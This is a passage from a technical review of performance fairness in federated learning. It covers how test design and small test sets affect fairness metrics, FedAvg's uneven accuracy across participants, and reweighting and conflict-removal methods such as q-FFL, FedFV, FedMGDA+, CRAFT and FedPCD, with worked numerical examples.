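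The choice of test data can reverse the ranking of participants. In a class-imbalanced split of MNIST, the participant with all ten digits has the highest standalone accuracy on the common test, but the participant with one digit scores higher when each is tested on its own data. A high fairness correlation computed from own-data tests could therefore mean that the participants with the fewest digits received the best models.

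The gain from a new method can also depend on how accuracy is measured. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) compares plain averaging of updates with UPGrad, another way to combine them, on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. With a strongly uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1), UPGrad raised accuracy on the central test set by 0.85 points, mean accuracy across participants by 2.60 points and the worst participant's accuracy by 2.91 points. Central test accuracy improved in seven of ten runs, while the participants' mean improved in all ten. With a more even split (α = 1), the three gains were 0.25, 0.20 and 0.01 points.

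When tests use participants' own data, the mean also depends on whether it weights examples or participants equally. On Li and colleagues' Shakespeare dataset, where each speaking role is a participant, the ordinary objective reached 51.1% averaged over examples and 61.4% averaged over roles. Their fairer objective reached 52.1% and 60.0%. It therefore seems to gain one point by the first average and lose 1.4 points by the second, although the figures for roles vary enough between runs that the loss may be chance. Their main results pair the average over examples with the variance across participants, so the variance is not calculated around the reported mean.

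### How much of the spread is chance

When a model is tested on each participant's own data, the test sets are often very small. If the model's true accuracy for a participant is p per cent and the test set has m independent examples, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a variance of p(100 − p)/m. This variance adds to the spread in measured accuracy between participants, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them.

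Small test sets could account for almost all of the apparent unfairness in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They generated a synthetic dataset in which the data of all 100 participants follow the same distribution, so there is no systematic reason for the model to favour anyone. Under FedAvg's objective, accuracy still had a variance of 85 between participants. Mean accuracy was 89.2%, but it was 70.9% for the worst tenth of participants and 100% for the best tenth. In the paper's main synthetic dataset, participants hold 127 examples on average, which leaves about 13 for testing. If the sizes were similar here, chance would account for a variance of about 89.2 × 10.8/12.7, or 76. The fairer objective did not reduce the variance, which was 88.

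Small test sets also inflate the variance in the Twitter data, where each of the 1,101 participants is an account with an average of 53 tweets, about five of them used for testing. Training with the ordinary objective gave a mean accuracy of 65.1% and a variance of 697 across accounts. Chance alone would have produced a variance of roughly 430 even if the model had been equally accurate for every account.

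Chance affects all methods tested on the same data to a similar degree, so a clear drop in variance from one method to another can still be real. The absolute figures are much harder to interpret. For example, the ordinary objective's worst-10% accuracy of 16% on the tweets partly reflects accounts that happened to have a few difficult tweets in their test sets. Larger test sets would reduce this effect, as would averaging each participant's accuracy over several random test splits before calculating the spread.

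## What accuracy does an ordinary shared model give each participant?

The accuracy that ordinary FedAvg gives a participant depends heavily on how much the participants' classes differ. Irshaid and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, using Dirichlet splits to divide the images among 100 participants. In each of 500 rounds, the server picked five or ten participants at random, and each trained for one epoch. The table gives averages over five runs, with each participant's accuracy measured on its own test images.

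| Participants per round | α | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Worst-10% accuracy (%) | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 61.0 | 13.7 | 37.1 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 1 | 71.9 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 64.4 | 11.7 | 43.3 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 1 | 72.9 | 5.7 | 63.3 | 0.994 |

With five participants per round, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 reduces mean accuracy by 24 points and worst-10% accuracy by 43 points. On Fashion-MNIST, mean accuracy falls only from 81.3% to 78.0%, but worst-10% accuracy falls from 69.1% to 30.4%.

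Some of the spread is again due to chance. If the 10,000 test images were divided equally, each participant would have 100, and chance would produce a standard deviation of about 4.5 points at α = 1. That is most of the 5.8 points in the table, so the model may be almost equally accurate for these participants. At α = 0.01, chance would produce about 5 of the 19.6 points, and the rest reflects real differences.

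In *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on α with a larger network. FedAvg's mean accuracy was 52.5% at α = 0.05 and 86.7% at α = 1. The number of participants mattered much less, with a mean of 56.7% for 50 participants and 54.1% for 100.

### Unequal sizes and unequal classes

A Dirichlet split can make both dataset sizes and classes uneven, so these results do not show which of the two lowers accuracy. Experiments that vary one at a time suggest that uneven classes matter more. In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021), accuracy was lowest when each participant had a single class and rose with the number of classes per participant, while unequal sizes had little effect on FedAvg. *The OARF Benchmark Suite* (2020) reports that unequal sizes reduced accuracy somewhat, but less than unequal classes did, and that making the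 sizes more unequal changed little. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that, with 30 participants, FedAvg and four other methods needed the same number of rounds to converge however unequal the sizes were.

In the power-law split (POW), each participant's data are drawn at random from the same pool, so a model that suits the largest participant also suits the smallest. A pure power-law split should therefore cause little performance unfairness, although these experiments report only overall accuracy.

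Wu and colleagues also raised the number of classes per participant from 10 to 50, apparently on CIFAR-100, and FedAvg's mean accuracy rose from 20.9% to 29.7%. In another series, apparently on CIFAR-10, participants had only some of the classes, and the classes differed in size. Mean accuracy fell from 48.7% when the largest class had 10 times as many examples as the smallest to 43.3% at 50 times and 35.3% at 100 times. The paper also gives standard deviations across participants, but they are hard to interpret because it describes testing on the complete test set, where a single shared model would have the same accuracy for everyone.

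Size becomes important when the small participants' data also differ from the larger participants' data. In an extreme case, *When More Parameters Hurt* (Naseer and Shoaib, 2026) divided 120,000 news articles among ten participants with α = 0.1. The largest participant had 34,742 articles and the smallest had 118, so the largest had about 294 times the averaging weight. In batches of 32, it also took 1,086 steps per epoch while the smallest took four. In the limit of small steps, where weights and step counts multiply, its influence would be about 80,000 times as large. FedAvg would therefore give almost no weight to anything the smallest participant needs that the largest does not.

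### How the shared model loses classes

Some participants' data differ in ways that no single model can fit. In an example from *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020), one participant labels positive numbers 1 and negative numbers 0, and another does the reverse. Each can reach zero error alone with a simple threshold rule, but any shared threshold rule has an average error of 50%, because every correct prediction for one participant is wrong for the other.

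Missing classes are a different problem, because the participants' labels do not contradict one another and a single network can learn to recognise all ten classes in CIFAR-10. Much of the lost accuracy must therefore come from how FedAvg trains, particularly between averaging steps.

During local training, each participant moves the shared model towards the best model for its own data. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hussaini, Theiß and Stein, 2025) discusses this effect as client drift. Local training also makes the model stop predicting classes that the participant lacks. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) traces this to the part of the usual loss that pushes examples away from the wrong classes.

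Having a few examples of a class does little to prevent a model from forgetting it during local training. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) measured forgetting for each class. The score was close to 1 for classes that were missing or scarce in a participant's data, and below zero, meaning improvement, for common classes. Reducing a scarce class from ten examples to five and then to none made little difference.

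The server's averaging can repair this damage if other participants in the same round have the class, but it can also add to the damage, because an average may lose what an individual participant has just learned. *Flashback* (2024) calls the original damage local forgetting and the loss from averaging aggregation forgetting. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) shows their combined effect when 10 of 100 participants train in each round. When participants' data were uneven, accuracy on classes that the previous shared model had predicted well often dropped sharply after a single round.

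A class can easily drop out of a round. Suppose 100 participants each have data from a single class, with ten participants for each of the ten classes. If the server picks five participants at random, any given class has a 58% chance of being absent. With ten participants per round, the chance falls to 33%. When a class is absent, all the training in that round pushes its score down.

### Participants who seldom take part

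This may explain why the number of participants per round matters so much when the data are very uneven. In experiments by Irshaid and colleagues, going from five to ten participants per round raised worst-10% accuracy by 11 points at α = 0.01 but by less than 2 at α = 1. Doubling the participants per round also doubled the total amount of training, which may account for some of the gain.

The same paper provides better evidence by testing a fairness method that stores absent participants' recent updates. With five participants per round, about 60% of all participants have missed all of the last ten rounds at any given time. This falls to about 35% with ten per round. At α = 0.01 and ten participants per round, the method reached a mean accuracy of 74.8% with ten rounds of stored updates and 59.3% without them, close to FedAvg's 57.5%. Absence from recent rounds therefore seems to be a large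 part of the problem.

In these experiments, every participant has the same chance of selection. In *Hidden in Rounds*, Bashir and Dagiuklas (2026) studied participants who persistently take part less often than others because of poor Wi-Fi. They simulated the wireless network to estimate each participant's chance of delivering an update, and compared training under these chances with training in which every participant had the same chance. The average chance was equal in both cases. They then looked at the most common class in the data of the participant least likely to take part.

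On Fashion-MNIST with α = 0.1, the shared model's accuracy on the least frequent participant's main class was between 1.0 and 2.6 points lower when participation was unequal. All the confidence intervals included zero, and the widest ran from −20 to +15 points, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. Bashir and Dagiuklas suggest that other participants made up for the absent one. With 100 participants, each class appeared in the data of 55 of them, and the least frequent participant had only nine examples of its main class. Other participants could not make up for one who was the only one with a class, or whose patients or handwriting were unlike anyone else's.

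### Who does better than alone?

A participant that gets low accuracy from the shared model may still do better with it than with a model trained only on its own data. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a shared model should have a clear advantage when local datasets are small and similar, while local models should do much better when participants' labels contradict one another. Studies on realistic data mostly find that participants gain from joining, especially those with little data.

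*FedRSPO+* (2026) treated each of 19 participants from PJM, an American electricity grid, in turn as a newcomer with limited data, and measured regret, the extra cost of decisions based on imperfect predictions. When newcomers had three days of their own data, average regret was 168.5 with their local models and 73.6 with the federated model. The federated model was better for all 19 with up to 30 days of data. With 60 days, it was better for all except the utility Penelec, whose local model did better.

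*FedIncome* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee, 2026) treated the 50 US states as separate lenders and trained models to estimate borrowers' incomes from more than a million loans. It measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in income that a model explains. On later loans, federated training was more accurate than local training for small, medium and large lenders, and the smallest gained most. These are group averages, so individual states may still have lost accuracy. States with fewer than 1,807 training loans gained 3.8 percentage points of R² over a model trained on all the data in one place, while the largest states did slightly worse. The best federated method was FedNova, which corrects for unequal numbers of local steps, so plain FedAvg might have divided the gains differently.

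Large participants have less to gain from a shared model. In *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026), a study of heart disease data from five participants, the shared model matched or beat the local model for four. For the largest participant, Framingham, the two models were within half a percentage point on the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

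The benchmark results at the start of this section are less favourable than these studies suggest. Irshaid and colleagues do not report standalone accuracies, but one can estimate what a participant could achieve without any learning. If each participant's class shares come from a separate Dirichlet draw over ten classes, its most common class makes up, on average, at least

(1 + α)/(1 + 10α)

of its data. At α = 0.01 this is 92%. A participant that always answered with its most common class would therefore be right more than nine times out of ten on its own kind of data, while FedAvg's model is right about half the time.

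At α = 0.1 the same rule would be right at least 55% of the time, compared with 61.0% for FedAvg. A properly trained local model would probably do better than the rule, so training alone could well be more accurate than FedAvg here too. At α = 1 the most common class makes up only about 29% of a participant's data, and FedAvg reaches 71.9%. Standalone models reached about 46% on CIFAR-10 when Xu and Lyu gave each participant 600 evenly mixed images, so at α = 1 the shared model probably helps almost everyone.

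With the same test set for everyone, the conclusion for α = 0.01 would be the opposite, so participants with very few classes gain from an ordinary shared model only if they expect to encounter the other classes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that methods that protect privacy or guard against faulty updates can also make local models stronger relative to the shared one, particularly for atypical participants.

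### Do pretrained models help the worst-served participant?

A model pretrained on a large body of text should need fewer examples to learn a new task, which might help participants with little data. Two studies from 2026 with the same lead author tested this and reported opposite results. In both, ten participants adapted a pretrained language model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Both studies compared the adapted model with TextCNN, a network with 2.7 million parameters and no pretraining.

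In the May study, Naseer and Shoaib used DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, and trained about 630,000 of them. The task was to sort articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. These are the mean accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-served participant, in per cent:

| α | TextCNN, mean | TextCNN, worst | DistilBERT, mean | DistilBERT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 80.8 | 30.7 |
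| 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 |

At α = 0.1, the gap between the mean accuracy and that of the worst-served participant is 50.1 points for DistilBERT and 32.2 for TextCNN. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that the large participants' updates overwrite what the smallest participant has learned, and that this does more harm in a pretrained model. At higher values of α, DistilBERT has the smaller gap.

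This comparison is open to doubt because it uses only one random division of the data and the two models were trained differently. TextCNN trained for five epochs per round and DistilBERT for one, with different training algorithms. The paper's results table also gives an accuracy of 54.5% for TextCNN's worst-served participant at α = 0.1, but its description of the training curves gives about 32%. If the lower figure is right, the worst-served participant had about equally low accuracy with both models.

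Each participant is tested on all test articles from the classes it has. At α = 1 and α = 5, practically every participant has all four classes, so their tests are identical and a single shared model must score the same for everyone. DistilBERT's gap of zero follows from this and does not show that pretraining made the model fairer. TextCNN's gaps of 5.6 and 3.1 points should be impossible if both models were tested this way, which suggests that they were evaluated differently.

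Naseer and Shoaib ran a second test on positive and negative tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset, where the result at α = 0.1 was reversed. The lowest accuracy for any participant was 18.6% with DistilBERT and 0% with TextCNN.

The September study, *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), has a stronger design. Naseer, Azhar and colleagues ran 313 experiments with three pretrained models of similar size: RoBERTa (trained on general web text), BERTweet (tweets) and PubMedBERT (biomedical abstracts). They used 20,000 training examples from each of three datasets and five random divisions for each combination of model and dataset. They trained the pretrained models and TextCNN on identical divisions for the same number of epochs. At α = 0.1, the smallest participant typically had about 20 examples.

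As a stricter measure, they also computed the F1 score on the whole test set for each class that a participant has. This score falls when the model wrongly assigns other articles to that class. For example, a participant with only sports articles could label everything "sport" and score 100% on the earlier study's test. Its F1 score would be only 0.4 on a test set with four equally common topics, because it would find every sports article but only a quarter of its "sport" labels would be right.

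The table shows how much higher the worst-served participant's score was with each pretrained model than with TextCNN, at α = 0.1:

| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERTweet | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +0.124 | +0.111 | +0.017 |
| Sentiment140 | +0.074 | +0.049 | +0.015 |
| PubMed abstracts | +0.140 | −0.019 | +0.208 |

Pretraining on text similar to the task's seems to help, most clearly on the PubMed abstracts, though RoBERTa did better than BERTweet on tweets. Ranking the three models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the words of a text, gave the correct order on every dataset. Naseer and colleagues found this relationship only after their preregistered predictor had failed. They then tested it by predicting a gain between 0.017 and 0.111 for DistilBERT on AG News, and measured 0.091. That range covers most of the gains in the AG News row, so the test was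 not very demanding. Perplexity predicted the average participant's score equally well, which suggests that a better-suited model helps everyone.

Only two gains, those of RoBERTa and PubMedBERT on the PubMed abstracts, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the largest gain raised the worst-served participant's score only from about 0.29 to 0.50.

The two studies conflict for DistilBERT on AG News at α = 0.1. In the first, the worst-served participant's accuracy was 24 points lower with DistilBERT than with TextCNN. In the second, the worst-served participant's F1 score was 0.091 higher with DistilBERT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and list the design changes, but they did not test how much each one mattered.

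Their other results suggest that the smaller dataset is not the explanation, since RoBERTa was still 0.083 ahead of TextCNN with all 120,000 articles. An unlucky division of the data is possible, but judging by its p-value, DistilBERT's advantage seems to have varied by only about 0.10 between divisions. Unequal training is a more likely explanation, because TextCNN had five times as many local epochs in the first study. When Naseer and colleagues matched the number of local steps exactly, RoBERTa's advantage on AG News grew from 0.124 to 0.338. The first study is therefore weak evidence that pretraining harms small participants.

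Naseer and colleagues also looked for the overwriting that the first study proposed. They measured the cosine of the angle between the smallest participant's update and the combined update, which is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.013, so the updates were almost at right angles. This is evidence against the two updates directly opposing each other, but unrelated updates with so many parameters would also be nearly at right angles, so the smallest participant may still have needed changes that the others' updates did not provide.

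Collaboration still mattered with a pretrained model in these experiments. When each participant adapted RoBERTa alone on AG News, the worst-served one scored 0.584 below the TextCNN baseline. With FedAvg, the worst-served participant scored 0.124 above that baseline. Pretraining mattered more when the same data were split among 50 participants, so each had less. The worst-served participant then scored zero in two of five runs with TextCNN, but between 0.79 and 0.84 in all five with RoBERTa.

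## How can one shared model be made to serve participants more evenly?

FedAvg fixes each participant's weight before training begins, usually at its share of the training examples. Methods that aim for performance fairness change this in two main ways. Some raise the weight of participants with high losses. Others compare the updates in each round and change the direction of the combined update when it would make the model worse for a participant.

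### Minimising the loss of the worst mixture

In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question weighting participants by how much data they hold, because the training data may not resemble the data on which people later use the model. A phone, for example, may take part in training only when it is charging and online. They imagine a server that can reach many expensive phones, 70% of them owned by technical users, and only a few phones of other kinds, 5% of them owned by technical users. If most phones in the world are of the other kinds, a model fitted to the pooled data suits technical users even though most users are not technical.

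They therefore assume that the data the model will meet are a mixture of the participants' data in unknown proportions λ_k, and minimise the loss on the worst such mixture:

min_w max_λ Σ_k λ_k F_k(w),

where the λ_k are not negative and add up to one. For any given w, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the participant with the highest loss. Unless the operator restricts the mixtures, the objective is simply the loss of the worst-served participant. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses the same assumption of an unknown mixture.

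Mohri and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner who picks w and an opponent who picks λ. Each step updates w by gradient descent on the currently weighted loss and raises each λ_k in proportion to F_k(w). The server then replaces the λ_k with the nearest nonnegative weights that sum to one. Finally, it returns the average of the models from all steps.

In the earlier example, participant A has 900 examples and the loss w², and participant B has 100 examples and the loss (w − 1)². At w = 0.1, the minimum of the size-weighted loss, A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. If the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, a step of size 0.1 raises them to 0.901 and 0.181. Subtracting 0.041 from each brings their sum back to one and leaves B's weight at 0.14. B's weight keeps rising as long as B's loss is higher than A's. The game reaches equilibrium at w = 0.5 with equal weights, where both losses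 are 0.25.

Even with unlimited data, the ordinary objective can leave the worst-off participant with a higher loss than the agnostic objective does. Mohri and colleagues prove this with two participants of equal size whose examples all have the same input. The first participant's label is always 1, and the second's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ordinary objective produces a model that gives label 1 a probability of 75%, with losses of 0.29 for the first participant and 0.84 for the second. The agnostic objective produces a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69 for both.

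This example also shows a weakness of the approach. The second participant's labels are coin flips, so no model could bring its loss below 0.69, whereas the first participant's loss could reach zero. The agnostic objective more than doubles the first participant's loss to lower the second's by 0.14. EAGLE, the method of Erraji and colleagues, avoids this by equalising loss gaps instead of losses.

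Small participants cause a second problem, because a model can fit a handful of examples well and still do badly on new data from the same source. Mohri and colleagues bound this risk, and if any mixture is possible, the bound depends on the smallest participant. For A and B, the sampling error in the bound is about as large as if the whole federation had only B's 100 examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping participants when there are many, and they add a penalty on mixtures that are far from proportional to dataset size. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) also uses groups, because a single phone typically has only a few hundred examples. Grouping makes the bound more useful but weakens the protection, since a participant can do badly inside a group that does well on average.

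### Raising losses to a power

The agnostic objective has no setting between size weighting and the worst case, apart from restrictions on the mixtures. Li and colleagues provide one with q-FFL, which minimises

f_q(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w)^(q+1)/(q + 1).

The formula is adapted from α-fairness, a rule for sharing capacity among users of wireless networks (this α is unrelated to the one in Dirichlet splits). The slope of f_q is the sum of the participants' slopes, each weighted by p_k F_k^q, so a participant's weight changes with its loss during training. At w = 0.1 with q = 1, A's weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B's is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. This reverses the nine-to-one ratio in A's favour, so the model moves towards B until the two weighted slopes cancel.

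The balance lies where 0.9w^(2q+1) = 0.1(1 − w)^(2q+1), which gives

w/(1 − w) = (1/9)^(1/(2q+1)).

| q | w | A's loss | B's loss | Size-weighted mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.213 |
| limit of large q | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With q = 0 the objective is the ordinary one, and as q grows the solution approaches the agnostic one. The first increases in q help B the most relative to the rise in the weighted mean loss. Going from q = 0 to q = 1 lowers B's loss by 0.35 and raises the mean by 0.05, while going from q = 5 to the limit lowers B's loss by only 0.05 and raises the mean by 0.04. Li and colleagues expect practitioners to train models with several values of q and pick one.

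### Why the step size has to change with q

Training models for several values of q would take a lot of computation if each value needed its own search for a good step size. A safe step size is roughly one divided by the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, and raising a loss to a power greatly changes its curvature. An untrained model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) of about 2.3. With q = 5, the slope is multiplied by 2.3⁵, or about 65. Once the loss has fallen to 0.5, the slope is multiplied by 1/32, so a step size that suits the end of training would be far too large at the start.

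Li and colleagues solve this with an upper bound on the curvature. If L bounds the curvature of F, then

L·F^q + q·F^(q−1)·‖∇F‖²

bounds the curvature of F^(q+1)/(q + 1) at the same point, where ‖∇F‖ is the steepness of F. The operator tunes the step size once, for q = 0, and takes L to be one divided by the result. The formula then supplies the step size for every other q.

In q-FedAvg, the server picks participants with probability p_k and sends them the model w. Each one trains as in FedAvg and obtains an update u_k. It also computes its loss F_k at the model it received. With some terms cancelled, the server's new model is

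w + Σ_k F_k^q u_k / Σ_k (F_k^q + q·L·F_k^(q−1)·‖u_k‖²).

The numerator gives more weight to updates from participants with high losses, and the denominator shortens the step when the curvature bound is high. When q = 0, the formula reduces to the plain average of the updates, and dataset sizes count only through each participant's probability of being selected.

Consider one round in which A is split into nine participants with 100 examples each, so that all ten participants are the same size, and all ten take part. Both loss curves have a curvature of 2, so L = 2 and the step size is 0.5. From w = 0.1, one local step takes each participant exactly to its own optimum. Each of the nine updates is −0.1, and B's is 0.9. With q = 1, the numerator is 9 × 0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the denominator is 9 × 0.03 + 2.43 = 2.70. The model moves by 0.72/2.70, or 0.27, to w = 0.37. This slightly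 overshoots the solution at 0.32, and the next round brings the model back to 0.33.

The formula follows from the curvature bound when a participant takes one local step on all of its data. With longer local training it is a heuristic, as Li and colleagues say. Participants can't minimise a power of their average loss in small batches, because that power is not an average over examples. They minimise their ordinary losses instead, and the server multiplies their updates by F_k^q. Each participant's weight therefore stays fixed for the whole round, even if its loss changes a lot during local training.

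Both reweighting methods also depend on participants reporting their losses honestly. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, point out that a participant can take over the agnostic objective by adding a constant to its loss. If B added 1, the two reported losses would be equal at w = 1, which is B's optimum, and A's loss would be 1. The same trick works on q-FFL, but has less effect when q is small.

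### When updates conflict

Reweighting helps one participant at another's expense. In the example with A and B this is unavoidable, because any change in w between 0 and 1 that helps one harms the other. A network with millions of parameters can change in many more directions, and some of them may help both.

*Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) defines two updates as conflicting if their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. According to the paper, the main danger is conflicting updates of very different lengths, because the longest one, often from a participant with a lot of data, then dominates the average.

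Suppose two participants of equal size, C and D, share a model with two parameters. C's update is (2.6, −0.8) and D's is (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average is (1, 0), and its inner product with D's update is −0.6. If D's update points in the direction in which D's loss falls fastest, a small step along the average would raise D's loss.

FedFV, the method of Wang, Fan and colleagues, removes such conflicts by projection. If update u_i conflicts with u_j, the server replaces u_i with

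u_i − (u_i·u_j/‖u_j‖²) u_j,

which takes away the part of u_i that points against u_j and leaves the two at right angles. C's update becomes (1.28, 0.96) and D's becomes (0.17, 0.56). Their average is (0.73, 0.76), and the server scales it to the length of the plain average, which gives (0.69, 0.72). The inner product with D's original update is now about 0.16, so a small step helps D as well as C.

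With more participants, the server projects each update against the others in turn, and the order matters because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. FedFV goes from the participant with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, so that the final average conflicts least with the update of the worst-served participant. The operator can also let a chosen share of participants, those with the highest losses, keep their updates unchanged, and if all participants do so, the result is FedAvg.

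Projecting gradients in pairs does not always remove every conflict. FedFV borrows its projections from PCGrad, an earlier method for training one model on several tasks. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* notes that PCGrad can raise the loss of some task when there are more than two.

### Directions that help everyone in the round

FedMGDA+ looks directly for a common direction. The server scales every update to length 1, then finds the non-negative weights λ_k that sum to one and make the weighted sum Σ_k λ_k û_k as short as possible, where û_k is participant k's scaled update. The inner product of this shortest sum with each û_k is at least the sum's own squared length, because otherwise shifting weight to that participant would make the sum shorter still. The shortest sum therefore has a positive inner product with every update, unless it is zero. *Federated Communication-Efficient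 Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes the original form of this rule, which has no scaling, as maximising the smallest improvement among the objectives.

For C and D, both weights are one half and the weighted sum is (0.18, 0.25), which makes the same angle with each update. Its length is only 0.31, and it would shrink towards zero if the updates pointed in more nearly opposite directions.

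When the shortest sum is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step lowers every participant's loss. Otherwise, according to *AdaFed* (2024), which builds on the same rule, the sum is a direction that helps everyone. A Pareto-stationary model can still serve participants unevenly. In the example with A and B, every w from 0 to 1 is Pareto-stationary. If both take part in every round, FedMGDA+ started at w = 0.1 stays there and leaves B with a loss of 0.81. With small steps from w = −1 it stops at w = 0, where B's loss is 1, and from w = 2 it stops at w = 1, where A's loss is 1. The survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this lack of control over the solution the main disadvantage of such methods.

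Hu and colleagues let the operator keep each weight within a distance ε of a preset value. With ε = 0 the preset weights apply, as in FedAvg, and with ε = 1 the weights are free. The limit caps the influence of any one participant, which helps against dishonest ones, but it can also let the combined update conflict with a participant's own update again. If C and D had preset weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε were 0.1, D's weight could not exceed 0.2, and the combined update would have an inner product of −0.45 with D's. The method also resists exaggerated losses. Adding a constant to a loss does not change the update, and scaling all updates to length 1 cancels the effect of multiplying a loss.

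FedLF (2024) adds evenness to the search for a common direction. According to Irshaid and colleagues, the server combines several directions, including an extra one that makes the participants' losses more even, and does this separately for each layer of the network. On this description, evenness affects which shared improvement the server chooses. FedLF would not move the model from w = 0.1 in the example, because no shared improvement exists there.

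### Correcting a reference direction

Two methods from 2026 start from a direction that seems good already and change it as little as possible. CRAFT, by Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, starts from the previous round's combined update, scaled to length 1. Call it r. The server looks for the direction v that minimises ‖v − r‖² subject to

û_k·v = ρ_k for every participant k in the round,

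where ρ_k is the participant's share of the round's examples. All the ρ_k are positive, so v conflicts with nobody. The solution has a closed form,

v = r + U⁺(ρ − Ur),

in which U is the matrix whose rows are the û_k and U⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that have none. The server solves the problem for each layer separately, so that a severe conflict in one layer doesn't suppress useful changes in another.

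C and D each have half the examples, so both inner products must be 0.5. With only two parameters, the only solution is (0.93, 1.32), whatever r is. A real network has far more parameters than a round has participants, so infinitely many directions meet the conditions, and the choice among them depends on r. Carrying over the last round's direction is meant to steady training when a round's participants are unrepresentative. CRAFT still favours large participants, because one with 90% of a round's examples gets a target of 0.9 and one with 10% gets 0.1.

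FedPCD, the method of Irshaid and colleagues, starts from the current round's FedAvg update, scaled to length 1 (call it ĝ). It solves the quadratic program

minimise ½‖v − ĝ‖² subject to û_k·v ≥ τ for every participant k,

where τ is a small positive number that sets how much progress each participant must make. If ĝ meets all the conditions, the server uses the FedAvg update unchanged. If not, the solution is ĝ plus a positive multiple of the update of each participant whose condition is binding.

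In the example, ĝ is (1, 0) and D's direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Let τ be 0.1. The inner product is −0.6, so it has to rise by 0.7. The shortest way to achieve this is to add 0.7 times D's direction:

(1, 0) + 0.7 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.58, 0.56).

The inner product with D's direction is now −0.348 + 0.448 = 0.1, as required. C's condition also holds, with an inner product of 0.39. The server then scales the result to the length of the original average, which gives (0.72, 0.69).

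CRAFT and FedPCD differ most when a participant is already doing well. Suppose ĝ is (1, 0) and a participant's direction is (0.8, 0.6), giving an inner product of 0.8. FedPCD with τ = 0.1 leaves the update unchanged because 0.8 already exceeds 0.1. A rule requiring exactly 0.1 would change the update to (0.44, −0.42) and remove most of this participant's progress. Irshaid and colleagues prove that "at least" conditions never need a larger correction than exact ones, given the same starting direction and targets.

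The table compares the methods on C and D. Here FedFV projects both updates and FedMGDA+ uses free weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the server's update and the participant's, so a negative value means the two conflict. The last column shows how heavily each method weights D's original update relative to C's.

| Method | Alignment with C | Alignment with D | D's weight relative to C's |
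|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.96 | −0.60 | 1.0 |
| FedFV | 0.45 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| FedMGDA+ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| CRAFT | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

All four fairness methods give D between 2.4 and 2.7 times C's weight. Changing the direction therefore also reweights the participants, but the weights depend on the angles and lengths of the updates, not on the losses. FedPCD gives a participant with a high loss no extra weight if its update agrees well enough with the average.

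*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* tested whether removing conflict helps more than simply giving small participants more weight. It used UPGrad, which projects each participant's update onto the set of directions that oppose no participant's update, then averages the results. The study kept UPGrad's steps the same length as FedAvg's to isolate the effect of direction. On CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and a Dirichlet split (α = 0.5), UPGrad raised accuracy by 0.78 points. Weighting all participants equally, regardless of conflict, gained as much, but turning the average by the same angle in a random direction did not. Conflict was by far the strongest in a split where five participants had two classes each and shared none, yet UPGrad had no detectable benefit there. The study did not run FedFV, FedMGDA+ or CRAFT, so it doesn't show that they work only by reweighting, but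 it suggests that any test of them should include equal weighting as a baseline.

### Stored updates for absent participants

A server can protect only participants whose updates it has, so FedFV and FedPCD keep old updates to represent participants who are absent from the current round.

FedPCD stores the latest update of each participant who took part in the last H rounds. Each stored update adds one more condition to the quadratic program, with the same τ, while ĝ still comes only from the current participants. If everyone has the same chance ρ of taking part in a round, the expected number of the N participants whom the program covers is

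N(1 − (1 − ρ)^(H+1)).

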